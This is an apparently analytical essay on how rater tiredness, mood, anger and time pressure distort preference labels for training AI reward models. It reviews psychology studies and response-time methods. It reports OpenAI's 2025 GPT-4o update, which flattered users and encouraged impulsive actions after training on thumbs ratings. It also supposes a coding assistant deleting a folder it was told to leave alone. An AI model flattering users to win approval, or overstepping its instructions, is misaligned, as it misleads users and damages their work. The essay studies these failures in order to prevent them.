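Studies in health care have much larger samples. *Assessing Decision Fatigue in General Practitioners’ Prescribing Decisions* (Maier, Powell and colleagues, 2024) examined 262,456 appointments with 2,909 Australian family doctors. The researchers predicted that tired doctors would prescribe more drugs that are easy to hand out and fewer that take effort to explain.

The odds that a doctor prescribed antibiotics rose by 8.7% for every 15 patients already seen that day. The odds fell by about a fifth for statins, which lower cholesterol, and by a quarter for osteoporosis drugs. These changes are consistent with doctors shifting towards the easier option. Under that explanation, prescriptions for opioids and benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, should also have risen, but opioids showed no clear change and benzodiazepines fell.

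The doctors did not see patients in random order. Maier and colleagues adjusted for features such as age and sex, but not for the reason for the visit. If people with infections tended to get later appointments than people coming for routine check-ups, antibiotic prescriptions would rise during the day even if the doctors never tired.

Andersson and colleagues avoided this problem by studying a Swedish medical helpline that assigns calls to nurses in a nearly random order. Two shifts overlapped in the early afternoon, when the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, and the afternoon nurses had worked for about half an hour and taken four. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before they saw the main data, which covered 231,076 calls. They predicted that tired nurses would more often give their own most common urgency rating for that type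 of complaint, and would rate calls as more urgent overall.

Neither happened, and in all the main tests the data were more than 22 times as likely if tiredness had no effect as if it had the predicted one. The pilot data help explain why other studies disagree. When the researchers simply compared calls by time of day, they saw a pattern that looked like decision fatigue, but different patients calling at different hours could have produced it.

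This is the strongest of the three tests, but Andersson and colleagues designed it to detect a change of about ten percentage points, so it could have missed a drift of three or four points like the one in the hate-speech labels. The nurses were also specialists with a patient on the phone, and had more reason to stay alert than someone comparing two poems.

Long shifts seem to produce more errors in radiology. *Fatigue in radiology* describes a study of ten trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. Senior colleagues' final readings differed seriously from the trainees' in 2% of scans from the last two hours of the shift, compared with 1% earlier. A filter that discarded all the readings from those last two hours would remove 49 without a serious discrepancy for each one that had one.

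Financial analysts may take more shortcuts when overworked. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 papers, including a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts. In that study, analysts who issued many forecasts in a day became less accurate and relied more on rules of thumb.

### Whether breaks help

Rest separates tiredness from learning better than position does, because a break should reverse tiredness but leave most of what a rater has learned intact. No trial seems to have randomly assigned breaks to preference raters, so this evidence also comes from outside preference rating.

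Andersson and colleagues compared calls that nurses on the Swedish helpline took just before and just after breaks of 8 to 40 minutes. They included a break only if the nurse had taken at least five calls in quick succession both before and after it. The nurses' ratings did not change in the predicted ways.

Taylor-Phillips, Clarke and colleagues (2012), in *Fatigue and performance in interpreting breast screening mammograms*, studied seven experts who read more than 170,000 breast X-rays at an English clinic. The experts called back 2.3% more women for further tests in the first ten cases after a break than in the next ten. Rest may have made them more alert, or they may have needed a few cases to settle into their usual standard. Calling back more women isn't necessarily better, because it can mean more false alarms.

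Two experts read each breast X-ray in England, normally in the same order, so both are most tired when they reach the last cases. The trial described in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)* had the second expert read some batches in reverse order, so that at least one of them would be fresh for every case. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that the trial included 1,194,147 women at 46 centres. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that the change was not effective. Either the experts' performance declined too little during a batch to matter, or reversing the order was a poor remedy.

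Examiners who mark spoken English tests are a closer parallel, since they score open-ended answers for hours at a time. Ling, Mollaun and Xi (2014) compared 72 of them on four schedules. Accuracy was fairly high on all four, but scoring tended to be better when shifts and stretches without a break were shorter. The examiners followed a detailed marking guide, so the study shows that rest can reduce errors but not whether tiredness changes what raters prefer.

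### The likely size of the effect in preference labels

The better-controlled studies suggest that a few hours of ordinary work change judgements by at most a few percentage points, though very long or compulsory shifts may have larger effects. When people's judgements do change, they tend to favour the option that takes less effort, such as leaving a tweet unflagged or not starting a patient on a preventive drug.

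It is unclear how that tendency would affect preference labels, because clicking on A takes no more effort than clicking on B. A tired rater might choose the shorter answer because it is quicker to read, or the longer one because it looks thorough. On a graded scale, "about the same" may be the easiest choice. If tired raters choose it more often and the developer drops ties, their tiredness would reduce the amount of data but introduce less bias.

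Discounting is also less useful when the drift is gradual. Suppose raters are evenly split between short and long answers at the start of a 50-comparison session, and their preference for short ones grows steadily by 4.5 points by the end, as large a change as in the offensive-language labels. The average shift is 2.25 points. Deleting the last ten labels from every session would discard a fifth of the data but reduce the average shift by only a fifth, to 1.8 points, because the labels in the middle have drifted too.

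Researchers have not yet measured whether preference labels drift within a session when each rater sees the pairs in a separate random order, whether tired raters contradict themselves more often than rested ones, or whether a break restores their earlier choices. They also haven't tested whether tired raters who favor short answers still favor them after reading carefully, which would help show whether those raters are taking a shortcut or their taste has changed. A company could answer most of these questions cheaply by randomly assigning breaks and repeating some pairs with the positions swapped. To reliably detect a shift of three percentage points, it would need about 4,400 independent labels from rested raters and the same number from tired ones.

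## Is anger a distortion or evidence?

Suppose two angry people each give a coding assistant a thumbs-down. One is angry because the assistant just deleted a folder it had been told to leave alone. The other is angry about a parking fine and has marked down a sound answer. The developer receives the same record from both, even though only the first person is angry about something the assistant did.

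Psychologists call anger an integral emotion when it is directed at the thing being judged, and an incidental emotion when it carries over from something else. In the interview *Jennifer Lerner on Emotions and Decision Making*, Lerner, a psychologist at Harvard, presents this distinction as one of the main lessons of *Emotion and Decision Making*, a review she wrote with Li and other colleagues. The review covers 35 years of research and concludes that emotions sometimes harm decisions and sometimes improve them.

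The source of a user's anger doesn't settle whether their label is right. A user may blame the assistant for deleting a folder that a backup program deleted, and a user angry about a parking fine may mark down an answer that really was bad. But a label given in integral anger, meaning anger about the thing being rated, is more likely to contain information about the answer.

### Moods carried over from elsewhere

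In two experiments reported in *Emotional Policy*, Small and Lerner (2008) asked people to recommend how much welfare assistance someone should receive. Some participants were angry or sad about something unrelated to the case. Compared with people in a neutral state, angry participants recommended less assistance and sad participants more. The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, but the difference between anger and sadness disappeared when the researchers limited how much attention participants could give to the decision.

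A rule that discounted labels from anyone in a "bad mood" would treat anger and sadness alike, though they can have opposite effects. In a group with both angry and sad raters, the average label might hardly move even if many individual labels changed. But anger may matter less when someone is choosing the clearer of two summaries than in welfare decisions, which involve what a person deserves.

Incidental anger also seems to fade once people feel the matter is settled. The Stanford Center on Longevity describes an experiment in which people watched a video of an adult beating a teenager, then judged four unrelated cases. People were more punitive if told that the adult had escaped punishment, but even-handed if told that the adult had been sufficiently punished. By the same logic, the parking fine might stop affecting the user's ratings once the council cancels it.

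Even anger about the matter at hand can distort a judgement. *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, by Small, Lerner and Fischhoff, reports an experiment that prompted either anger or sadness in a national sample of Americans and then asked them about the September 11 attacks. The angry group gave more causes for the attacks than the sad group did. An angry user may similarly be too quick to blame the assistant for a missing folder.

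One theory of why moods carry over is that people treat their feelings as information. When people judge whether they like something, they check how they feel, and may mistake a leftover mood for a reaction to it. Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore tested this in 1983 in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one experiment, 61 students described a recent happy or sad event before rating their lives. In another, a researcher telephoned 84 students on sunny or rainy days. Students called on sunny days said they were more satisfied with their lives, but only if the caller had not drawn their attention to the weather.

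Much larger studies have failed to reproduce the weather result. In *Rain & Happiness*, Simonsohn (2015) notes that the original effect was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, larger than the gap of about 1.5 points between people who had married in the past year and people who had been widowed. An analysis of 90,000 Australian survey responses found almost no effect of weather on life satisfaction, and a study of a million Americans found none. Simonsohn adds that these results don't refute the theory, since the larger studies didn't measure mood and weather may barely affect mood.

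If the theory is right, developers could reduce the effect of incidental moods by asking raters how they feel before they start, which would help raters allow for their mood. But the weather experiment only weakly supports this remedy, because its main result did not hold up.

A bad mood can raise ratings as well as lower them, which would make it harder for a developer to correct the labels afterwards. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* describes an experiment that put people in a pleasant or an unpleasant room. Those in the unpleasant room rated their lives as worse but their own housing as better, apparently because it compared well with the room. In another experiment, people rated funny film clips more highly after an upsetting film than after a cheerful one. A rater who has just read a distressing conversation might likewise overrate the next cheerful answer. A developer who added points to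 offset the rater's bad mood would make that error larger.

A mood unrelated to the answers should affect a thumbs-down more than a comparison between two answers. Suppose a user privately scores answer A at 2 and answer B at 1, and anger about a parking fine lowers both scores by 1.5. The gap is still 1, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the user picks A 73% of the time, as before. If the user rates A alone, and the chance of a thumbs-up follows the same curve, that chance falls from 88% to 62%. A mood can still change a comparison if it affects the two answers differently, for example by making a warm tone irritating.

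### When low mood sharpens judgement

Unhappy people may be better at some kinds of checking. In *Happy Believers and Sad Skeptics?*, the psychologist Joseph Forgas reviews experiments on tasks that need close attention, such as judging whether claims are true, resisting misleading information and detecting deception. People in a low mood were less gullible than people in a good mood. One of the studies, *On being happy and gullible* (2008), found that low mood made people more sceptical and better at spotting lies. *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection* tests the theory that sad people pay more attention than happy people to a message's content and rely less on cues such as the speaker's manner.

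A rater looking for errors in a long, confident answer has a similar task. If these results carry over, a cheerful rater's approval needs checking more than a gloomy rater's criticism does.

The evidence is not entirely consistent, though. Forgas also found that happy people were more likely to attribute someone's behaviour to character and overlook the situation. Stalder and Cook reproduced this only among participants who were already having a good day, and warned that Forgas's task might have hinted at the answer he expected. *Sadness and Susceptibility to Judgmental Bias* found that sad people's estimates were more strongly influenced by a number they had seen beforehand. A sad rater might therefore stay too close to a suggested score on the screen.

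Anger doesn't seem to bring the same benefit as sadness. In *Anger Increases Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Greenstein and Franklin (2020) showed people an event, gave them false details about it, and later asked where they thought each detail had come from. Between these stages, participants did tasks that made them angry or kept their mood neutral. The angry participants accepted more of the false details that one would expect in such an event. An angry rater might also be more likely to accept a plausible error.

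### The missing experiment on raters

No published study seems to have randomly assigned raters to different moods and compared their preference labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk list such an experiment as future work, with raters in either a neutral or a stress-induced condition. They say it would need ethical review because it could retraumatise participants.

Some chatbot studies come close to testing how mood affects ratings. *How Human is AI?* (2026) randomly assigned people to express anger, blame or praise in response to ChatGPT's first answer, or to stay neutral. It gave them a definition and an example of the emotion to express, so it tested the effects of angry words, which people can type without feeling angry. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) gave people fictional situations with emotions attached, measured their mood with 20 questions, and then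 randomly assigned them to talk to one of two chatbots. The experiment compared the two chatbot designs, so it doesn't show how mood affects ratings.

A worker who labelled tweets for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023) said that on some days they felt the world had become too sensitive, and might then mark a tweet as "non-hate speech". This suggests that incidental mood can affect labels, but doesn't show how often or by how much.

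*Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) nevertheless proposes choosing labellers partly by their mood and fatigue. It favours positive moods, citing workplace research in which happier employees worked faster and turned more calls into sales. Speed and motivation also help in labelling, but Forgas's results suggest that a developer who selected cheerful raters might get more labels but catch fewer errors.

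An experiment could test both possibilities by assigning raters to watch an angry, sad or neutral film clip, then giving them all the same pairs to compare, some with planted errors. If sad raters caught more errors than neutral ones, sadness would be an advantage. If angry raters caught as many errors as neutral ones but chose differently on matters of style, anger would have changed their preferences without making them less careful.

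### When anger is a fitting response

In *The Aptness of Anger*, the philosopher Srinivasan (2018) argues that anger can be the right response to a situation even when it makes things worse. She begins with a 1965 debate in Cambridge between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Baldwin spoke about the injustices done to Black Americans. Buckley largely accepted that these had happened, but urged a pragmatic approach and warned that anger would lead to conflict. Srinivasan objects that this changes the subject, because whether anger is useful is a separate question from whether there is something worth being angry about.

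She compares this to an unfaithful lover who tells an angry partner to calm down because anger will only lead to more cheating. The prediction may be accurate, but it doesn't address the betrayal.

Anger differs from disappointment, on her account, because it presents something as a violation of how things ought to be. She sets out several conditions for anger to be apt, without claiming that the list is complete:

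- A genuine violation has taken place.
- The angry person knows about it.
- The violation is what motivates the anger.
- The anger is in proportion to it.

The user with the deleted folder can meet all four conditions. The user with the parking fine fails the third, because nothing in the answer motivated the anger. Someone who reasonably but wrongly believes that the assistant deleted the folder fails the first, and Srinivasan would call that anger excusable but not apt. Someone who stays furious for a week over a misplaced comma fails the fourth, even though the comma is an error.

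A developer can ask the same questions about a complaint. Logs may show whether the assistant deleted the folder, and the user's message may show whether the user is angry about that. If the fault is real but the anger seems excessive, the developer can correct the fault without judging how serious it is by how strong the language is.

Srinivasan also distinguishes a person's reasons for being angry from the causes of their anger. People often dismiss a woman's anger by calling her shrill, which explains the anger by her character and ignores what she is angry about. Similarly, if a user complains that the assistant destroyed their work and a developer deletes the complaint simply because the user was angry, the developer has classified the user's state and ignored what the user said.

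Srinivasan is writing about oppression, and a lost folder is a much smaller matter. A chatbot also may not be able to commit a moral wrong, although the company that released it can be careless. Still, she allows that anger might respond to violations of non-moral standards, and ignoring an explicit instruction would violate one.

One of her conditions is that a person's own reason for being angry must match the fact that justifies the anger. Fakhoury (2021) rejects this requirement in *Oppositional Anger*. A user might complain about an assistant's smug tone when the more serious problem is that it ignored their instructions. If Fakhoury is right, a developer shouldn't dismiss the anger just because the user named the wrong fault.

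Srinivasan's idea of "affective injustice" is another reason to be cautious about discounting angry feedback. Victims of injustice often have to choose between expressing justified anger and improving their situation, because others use the anger as a reason to ignore them. A filter that removes angry complaints would force a milder version of this choice on users, who would have to stay calm for their feedback to count.

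Such a filter could also hide failures that affect one group more than another. Suppose an assistant fails 30% of users who write in a certain dialect and 10% of other users, and everyone it fails complains. After repeated failures, 80% of the dialect users' complaints are angry, compared with 40% of the others'. If the developer keeps only the calm complaints, both groups have a complaint rate of 6%, and the data no longer show the threefold difference in failures.

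### Complaints in chat logs

A justified complaint is evidence of a fault, but training on complaints may not improve a model. Liu and colleagues got mixed results when they tried it in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*. They used conversations from Chatbot Arena and WildChat, a collection of everyday chats, and labelled the user messages in 109 of them by hand. Feedback was common, especially late in a conversation, but praise was rare. The model had refused in fewer than 3% of cases, whether or not users complained, so most complaints were about unsatisfactory answers.

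The researchers then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that had drawn complaints. In one version it saw the complaint, and in the other it answered the user's request from scratch. When they trained a small model, Mistral-7B, on the WildChat rewrites, it scored better with the complaint-informed versions on the test of short questions (6.32 against 5.77) but much worse on the harder test (31.8 against 51.7). Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess at unstated wishes may make a model worse at following clear instructions.

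Some of the noise came from the method used to find feedback. When GPT-4o-mini checked every message in a conversation, it found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Better detection might therefore make the same complaints more useful.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, offer another explanation for the poor results. They argue that complaints help models correct their answers, but that AI judges often fail to detect the corrections. Their study used 1,000 examples of real user feedback, after another model had removed complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as saying, after asking for a pasta recipe, that it should have been vegan. That model classed just under half of the feedback as relevant to everyone.

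Two models then tried to improve the original answers, with and without the complaint.

| Model revising the answer | Fixed the problem without the complaint | Fixed it with the complaint | AI judge chose the fixed answer when only the version with the complaint had fixed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, a smaller model | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, saw the request and the two revised answers but not the complaint. It often preferred answers with stylistic improvements. Liu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. On Chatbot Arena conversations, a reward model preferred the rewrite informed by the complaint in 19% of cases when it saw only the original request, and in 48% when it also saw the complaint.

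However, another AI model decided whether each problem had been fixed, and on real conversations its verdicts agreed only weakly with a human's, at 0.24, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also made four faulty versions of each of 500 sound answers, planting a different kind of error in each version. Agreement on these was much better, at 0.81. Complaints that explained how to fix the error raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 96% and the smaller model's from 43% to 78%.

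In a smaller test with planted errors, even a bare statement that the answer was wrong raised the larger model's success rate from 86% to 90% and the smaller model's from 49% to 60%. An outburst with no explanation can therefore be useful if it is about the answer.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model on the corrections, so the disagreement with Liu and colleagues remains open. Neither study compared angry complaints with calm ones. Their results do suggest that developers could use an angry complaint without deciding how much to trust the user's mood. Developers could have a model revise the answer, check the revision against the reported fault, and train on it only if the fault was real.

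### Counting swear words

Some companies already record signs of anger. On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally leaked about 512,000 lines of code from Claude Code, its coding assistant. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* reports that the code searched users' messages for profanity, insults and phrases such as "this sucks", and apparently logged that the user had expressed negativity. It matched fixed patterns of text, which is much cheaper than having a language model read every message.

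Alex Kim, an independent developer who analysed the code, said the flag didn't change the model's responses. He described it as a "product health metric" that would show whether frustration rose or fell between releases. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Counting swear words doesn't distinguish integral anger from incidental anger, because "This sucks" may refer to the assistant's work, the user's own code or a parking fine. It also misses people who are furious but polite, and flags people who swear when they are happy.

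These errors matter less when a company compares releases. Suppose that 2% of messages contain angry words for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and another 1% do because of its mistakes. If a new release doubles the second figure, the total rises from 3% to 4%. The company can attribute the extra percentage point to the release without knowing why any particular user was angry, as long as the mix of users and their other troubles stays the same. But if it used angry words to label individual answers as bad, it would wrongly blame the assistant in two-thirds of flagged cases before the release and half of them after it.

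A company that flags frustrated users could later use those flags to weight their feedback in training, subject to any legal limits on inferring people's emotions. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told Scientific American that how a company uses such a signal is a separate question from how it collects it, and that signals can move into other parts of a product without users expecting it.

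### Discounting anger but keeping delight

A developer who discounts angry disapproval but gives pleased approval full weight can teach a model to flatter. Suppose users ask an assistant whether their program is ready to release. One answer says the program looks excellent, and the other points out a bug. Each answer receives 100 ratings, some after users have released the program.

| Rating | Flattering answer | Candid answer |
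|---|---|---|
| Delighted thumbs-up | 50 | 15 |
| Calm thumbs-up | 10 | 50 |
| Calm thumbs-down | 10 | 30 |
| Angry thumbs-down | 30 | 5 |
| **Approval, counting everything** | **60%** | **65%** |
| **Approval without angry ratings** | **86%** | **68%** |
| **Approval without angry or delighted ratings** | **50%** | **63%** |

The candid answer scores higher than the flattering one when every rating counts. It scores much lower when the developer removes only the angry ratings, because most of those came from people whose release had failed after the assistant praised it. Removing the delighted ratings as well puts the candid answer ahead again, but discards 80 of the flattering answer's 100 ratings.

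The effect of removing angry ratings depends on what makes people angry. If users are mostly angry about bad news, removing those ratings protects candid answers. A developer would need to know what usually causes the anger before using such a filter, and the cause may differ between topics.

Approval deserves suspicion too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of preference data by Sharma and colleagues, who found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched their own views. Liu and colleagues noticed that some users praised a model for going along with requests it should have refused. In the Chatbot Arena data, the prompts that led to praise were on average lower in quality than randomly chosen ones.

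OpenAI's experience in 2025 shows what can happen when approval has too much influence. On 24 April it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

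OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that a model update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company still considered these ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believed that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, so the company couldn't blame the ratings alone.

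OpenAI had tested the update on a small group of users before release, and they seemed to like it. Those tests relied partly on the same thumbs ratings, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that had learned to please raters, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. It later called launching the update a mistake.

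OpenAI did not say that it had discounted angry ratings, so the episode is evidence about the risks of training on approval rather than the effects of filtering them out. But such a filter would have removed some of the thumbs-down ratings that could have offset the approval.

In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This could help with the flattered programmer, who gives a thumbs-up on Monday and comes back furious on Thursday when the release fails. A developer who discounted Thursday's complaint because the programmer was angry would be left with Monday's praise.

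## Rushed raters, sure raters and the effect of pay

Whoever organises the work often causes haste, for example by setting a five-minute timer, whereas a rater may bring tiredness or anger from home. Haste also seems easier to detect, since many rating systems record response time, the time between seeing a comparison and answering it. But a rater may also answer quickly because the choice was easy.

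### Five minutes for an essay

The Communications Workers of America, a trade union, and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States and interviewed 15 for the union's report *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). Their median wage was $15 an hour. For 69% of them, the job set an "average estimated time" for each task, and more than half of those workers said it was often too short to do the task accurately.

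One former worker for Outlier, a platform that supplies training data, described having about five minutes to read an essay-length text, grade it and write feedback. A fact-checker who worked on Google projects through a subcontractor also had five minutes per task. Short limits go back at least to Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, whose raters sometimes had as little as three minutes, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*.

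Reading two 500-word answers takes just over four minutes at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute. A rater with a five-minute limit then has about 50 seconds to compare them and check any facts.

Some workers earn less per hour if they take longer. A worker at Telus, another contractor, told the Communications Workers of America that a video for review could last three hours, but that the company paid for only five minutes. Other Telus workers reported earning $14 an hour. At that rate, five minutes pays $1.17, so someone who spends ten minutes on the task earns $7 an hour.

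Google says it isn't the raters' employer. After GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that supplies many of them, laid off more than 200 people in 2025, a Google spokesperson said that GlobalLogic and its subcontractors were responsible for working conditions. Goreja (2025), in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off*, also quotes the spokesperson as saying Google audits its suppliers against a code of conduct. GlobalLogic declined to comment for Fraizer's *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (2025). Both articles were about layoffs, pay and union organising, and Google did not mention time limits in its statements to either.

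The survey came from a union that was organising these workers, and its respondents did many kinds of data work besides comparing answers. It is good evidence that people feel rushed, but it didn't measure how more time would change their labels.

### Why a quick answer is ambiguous

Psychologists often describe quick choices with the drift-diffusion model. In this model, a person weighing two answers keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. Each moment of thought pushes the total towards one answer or the other, with some random error. When the total reaches the threshold for one answer, the person chooses it.

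Two numbers control the result. The drift, v, is the average rate at which evidence builds up for the answer the person prefers, so it measures the strength of the preference. The threshold, a, is the amount of evidence the person requires, so it measures caution. With the random error scaled to one unit, the model gives:

P(choosing the preferred answer) = 1/(1 + exp(−2av))

mean decision time = (a/v) × tanh(av)

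The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. The first formula is the Bradley-Terry model again, with a score gap of 2av. The table compares an ordinary rater with one who has a stronger preference and one who is in a hurry. The times are in arbitrary units and exclude reading.

| Rater | Caution (a) | Strength of preference (v) | Chooses the preferred answer | Mean time | Average choice divided by mean time |
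|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 1 |
| Sure | 1 | 2 | 98% | 0.48 | 2 |
| Rushed | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.23 | 2 |

In the last column, each choice of the preferred answer counts as +1 and each choice of the other as −1. The rushed rater averages 0.73 − 0.27, or 0.46, and dividing by 0.23 gives 2. In general this ratio equals v/a, so halving a rater's caution raises it as much as doubling the strength of the preference. A method that treats all raters as equally cautious would give the rushed rater the same estimated strength of preference as the sure one.

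Ignoring time leads to the opposite error. Fitting to choices alone gives a score gap of 2 for the ordinary rater and 1 for the rushed rater, although both have the same preference.

Using both measures would solve the problem. Multiplying the score gap (2av) by the ratio (v/a) gives 2v², which doesn't depend on caution (a). For the rushed rater, 2v² is 1 × 2 = 2, so v is 1. For the sure rater, it is 4 × 2 = 8, so v is 2. But estimating both the 73% and the 0.23 requires enough answers from one person in one state, so a developer with a single quick label can't separate the two explanations.

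Discounting every quick label would therefore be a mistake. For a question with a right answer, the log-odds rule gives the ordinary rater a weight of 2, the rushed rater 1 and the sure rater 4. If a developer gave all quick labels half the ordinary weight, the rushed rater's label would be weighted correctly, but the sure rater's label would get a quarter of the weight it should have.

Buying more rushed labels is also a poor substitute for giving people time. Three rushed raters take slightly less decision time in total than one ordinary rater (0.69 against 0.76), but their majority picks the better answer only 82% of the time, compared with 88% for the ordinary rater. Counting reading time makes the rushed raters compare even less well, because all three have to read both answers.

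In this simple version of the model, haste adds noise but never reverses a preference. Someone who saves time by skimming may do worse, because skimming changes the evidence they use. Suppose the better answer is short and exact and the other is long and polished. A skimmer who judges by polish might have a drift of −1, and with a caution of 0.5 would choose the better answer only 27% of the time. Collecting more labels from skimmers would then make the reward model more confident in the wrong answer.

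### Learning from response times

Several research groups have nevertheless tried to use response times to learn how strongly people prefer one option. Response times could help most when choices are nearly unanimous. With a caution of 1, raters choose the preferred option 98% of the time at a preference strength of 2 and over 99.9% of the time at a strength of 4. These cases would be hard to tell apart from a hundred choices, but the mean response time falls by about half, from 0.48 to 0.25.

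*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to a program that has a fixed time to find a person's favourite option by asking them to choose between pairs. The program divides the average choice for each pair by the average response time, then uses the ratios to estimate how much each feature of the options matters to the person. The researchers fitted the model to each participant in three datasets of real choices and response times, then simulated further choices. The program consistently picked the wrong favourite less often when it used response times than when it used choices alone.

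Their method handles differences between people by treating each person separately. If one participant is twice as cautious as another, the first person's ratios are all half as large, but that person's ranking of the options stays the same. However, the method requires each person's caution to stay constant. If a rater compares one pair calmly and another in a hurry, the second preference will look too strong. Li and colleagues warn that response times may be unreliable in crowdsourcing, where workers' attention varies, and suggest tracking eye movements to filter out bad data.

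Training a reward model is harder, because developers usually have only one or a few labels for each pair and can't average the response times. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) proposes a two-stage method. The first stage roughly estimates each pair's score gap and expected response time. The second trains the reward model on choices and times together, using a formula designed so that small errors in those estimates almost cancel out.

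In one simulation with 2,000 pairs, the method reduced the mean squared error in the estimated rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 when caution was 0.5, and from 20.2 to 10.1 when it was 2.5. The improvement is larger for cautious raters because their choices are closer to unanimous. The researchers also used real images from a dataset of about 500,000 examples, but a computer model generated the choices and response times.

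Sawarni and colleagues assume that everyone has the same preferences and the same level of caution. If everyone does share one level of caution, not knowing it does no harm, because every estimated reward is divided by the same number. But if half the labels come from raters with a caution of 1 and half from rushed raters with a caution of 0.5, the rushed raters' preferences look twice as strong as they are, so the method would count their feedback more heavily instead of discounting it.

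Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make a weaker assumption, relying only on the order of each rater's response times. They sort each rater's comparisons from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give faster ones larger score gaps. Using only the order keeps one very long pause from distorting the results, and ranking each rater separately avoids comparing a slow reader's times with a fast reader's. In simulations with artificial response times, the method matched ordinary training with 61% to 83% of the data.

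It did poorly with real response times from MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot answers and four people judged each pair. The researchers concluded that response time was not a useful signal of preference strength in this dataset, perhaps because raters also had to report how strong their preference was and give reasons, which lengthened the recorded times. Agreement among the four raters worked much better, raising the score on a separate test of reward models by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary training.

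Ranking each rater's labels separately doesn't correct for haste either, because the same person may work carefully in the morning and rush in the evening. The evening labels would then seem to express the strongest preferences. Kaufmann and colleagues note that developers could group labels by session as well as by rater, which would help if a whole session was rushed. It would not help if someone skimmed a single pair just before a timer ran out.

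An older method treats very quick answers as a possible sign of carelessness. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, estimate a normal range of times for each task and assume that careless workers' times are likely to fall well outside it. They tested the method on data from workers paid one cent per judgement on whether a web link matched a name in a news article. It classified the links up to 11% more accurately than existing methods.

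In the same data, workers who were unusually fast or slow across all their tasks tended to give worse answers. Depending on the task, though, accuracy could rise, fall or stay level as people took longer. A single cut-off, such as discarding answers given in under 20 seconds, would therefore improve the data for some tasks and worsen it for others.

*ResponseRank* would treat a five-second choice between two long answers as a strong preference, while Venanzi and colleagues would probably treat it as careless. Reading time can settle the extreme cases, because nobody reads 1,000 words in five seconds. In other cases, a developer needs further evidence to distinguish a hurried reading from an easy choice, such as a second judgment on the same pair.

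### What time limits do to judgements

Experiments that impose time limits are more informative than records of how long people chose to take. In 2010, Milosavljevic and colleagues asked people to choose between foods under high and low time pressure. The drift-diffusion model fitted both sets of choices well, and time pressure mainly affected the threshold and the variability of the drift. People under pressure resemble the rushed rater in the table, though choosing between foods, unlike rating text, involves no reading.

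Time limits can also improve labels. In 2016, Maddalena and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge whether documents were relevant to a search query and compared their answers with experts' judgements. Workers did better with a time limit than without one, and did best with 25 to 30 seconds per document. A limit may keep people focused or discourage them from multitasking.

Krishna and colleagues went further that year by showing workers a rapid stream of items and asking them to press a key whenever they saw the right kind. The pace made mistakes inevitable, so the researchers showed the items to several workers in different random orders and estimated which item each keypress referred to. This method often produced labels about ten times as fast as ordinary majority voting. They tested it on tasks such as verifying images and classifying the sentiment of text.

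These results don't justify a five-minute limit for comparing two long answers. A worker can recognise a dog in a fraction of a second, but no statistical correction can reveal an error in the last paragraph if none of the raters had time to reach it. But the search experiment suggests that removing all limits isn't necessarily best. A developer could find a suitable limit by randomly assigning raters different amounts of time and checking how often they catch errors planted in the answers.

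Haste is more harmful when it biases people in the same direction. In *Automating Automaticity* (2023), Agan and colleagues argue that people show more prejudice in snap decisions than in deliberate ones, so an algorithm trained on quick behaviour may learn prejudices that its users wouldn't endorse. In a laboratory experiment, algorithms trained on more automatic behaviour were more biased.

Agan and colleagues also compared two Facebook algorithms, News Feed and People You May Know, in the United States and India. People react to posts in the News Feed with little thought, but choose more deliberately among suggested friends. The News Feed algorithm favoured posts from the user's own group. White Americans, for example, were less likely to see posts by their Black friends. The researchers detected no bias in the friend suggestions. The audit fits the laboratory result, but it doesn't prove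 on its own that quick behaviour caused the bias, because the two algorithms differ in other ways.

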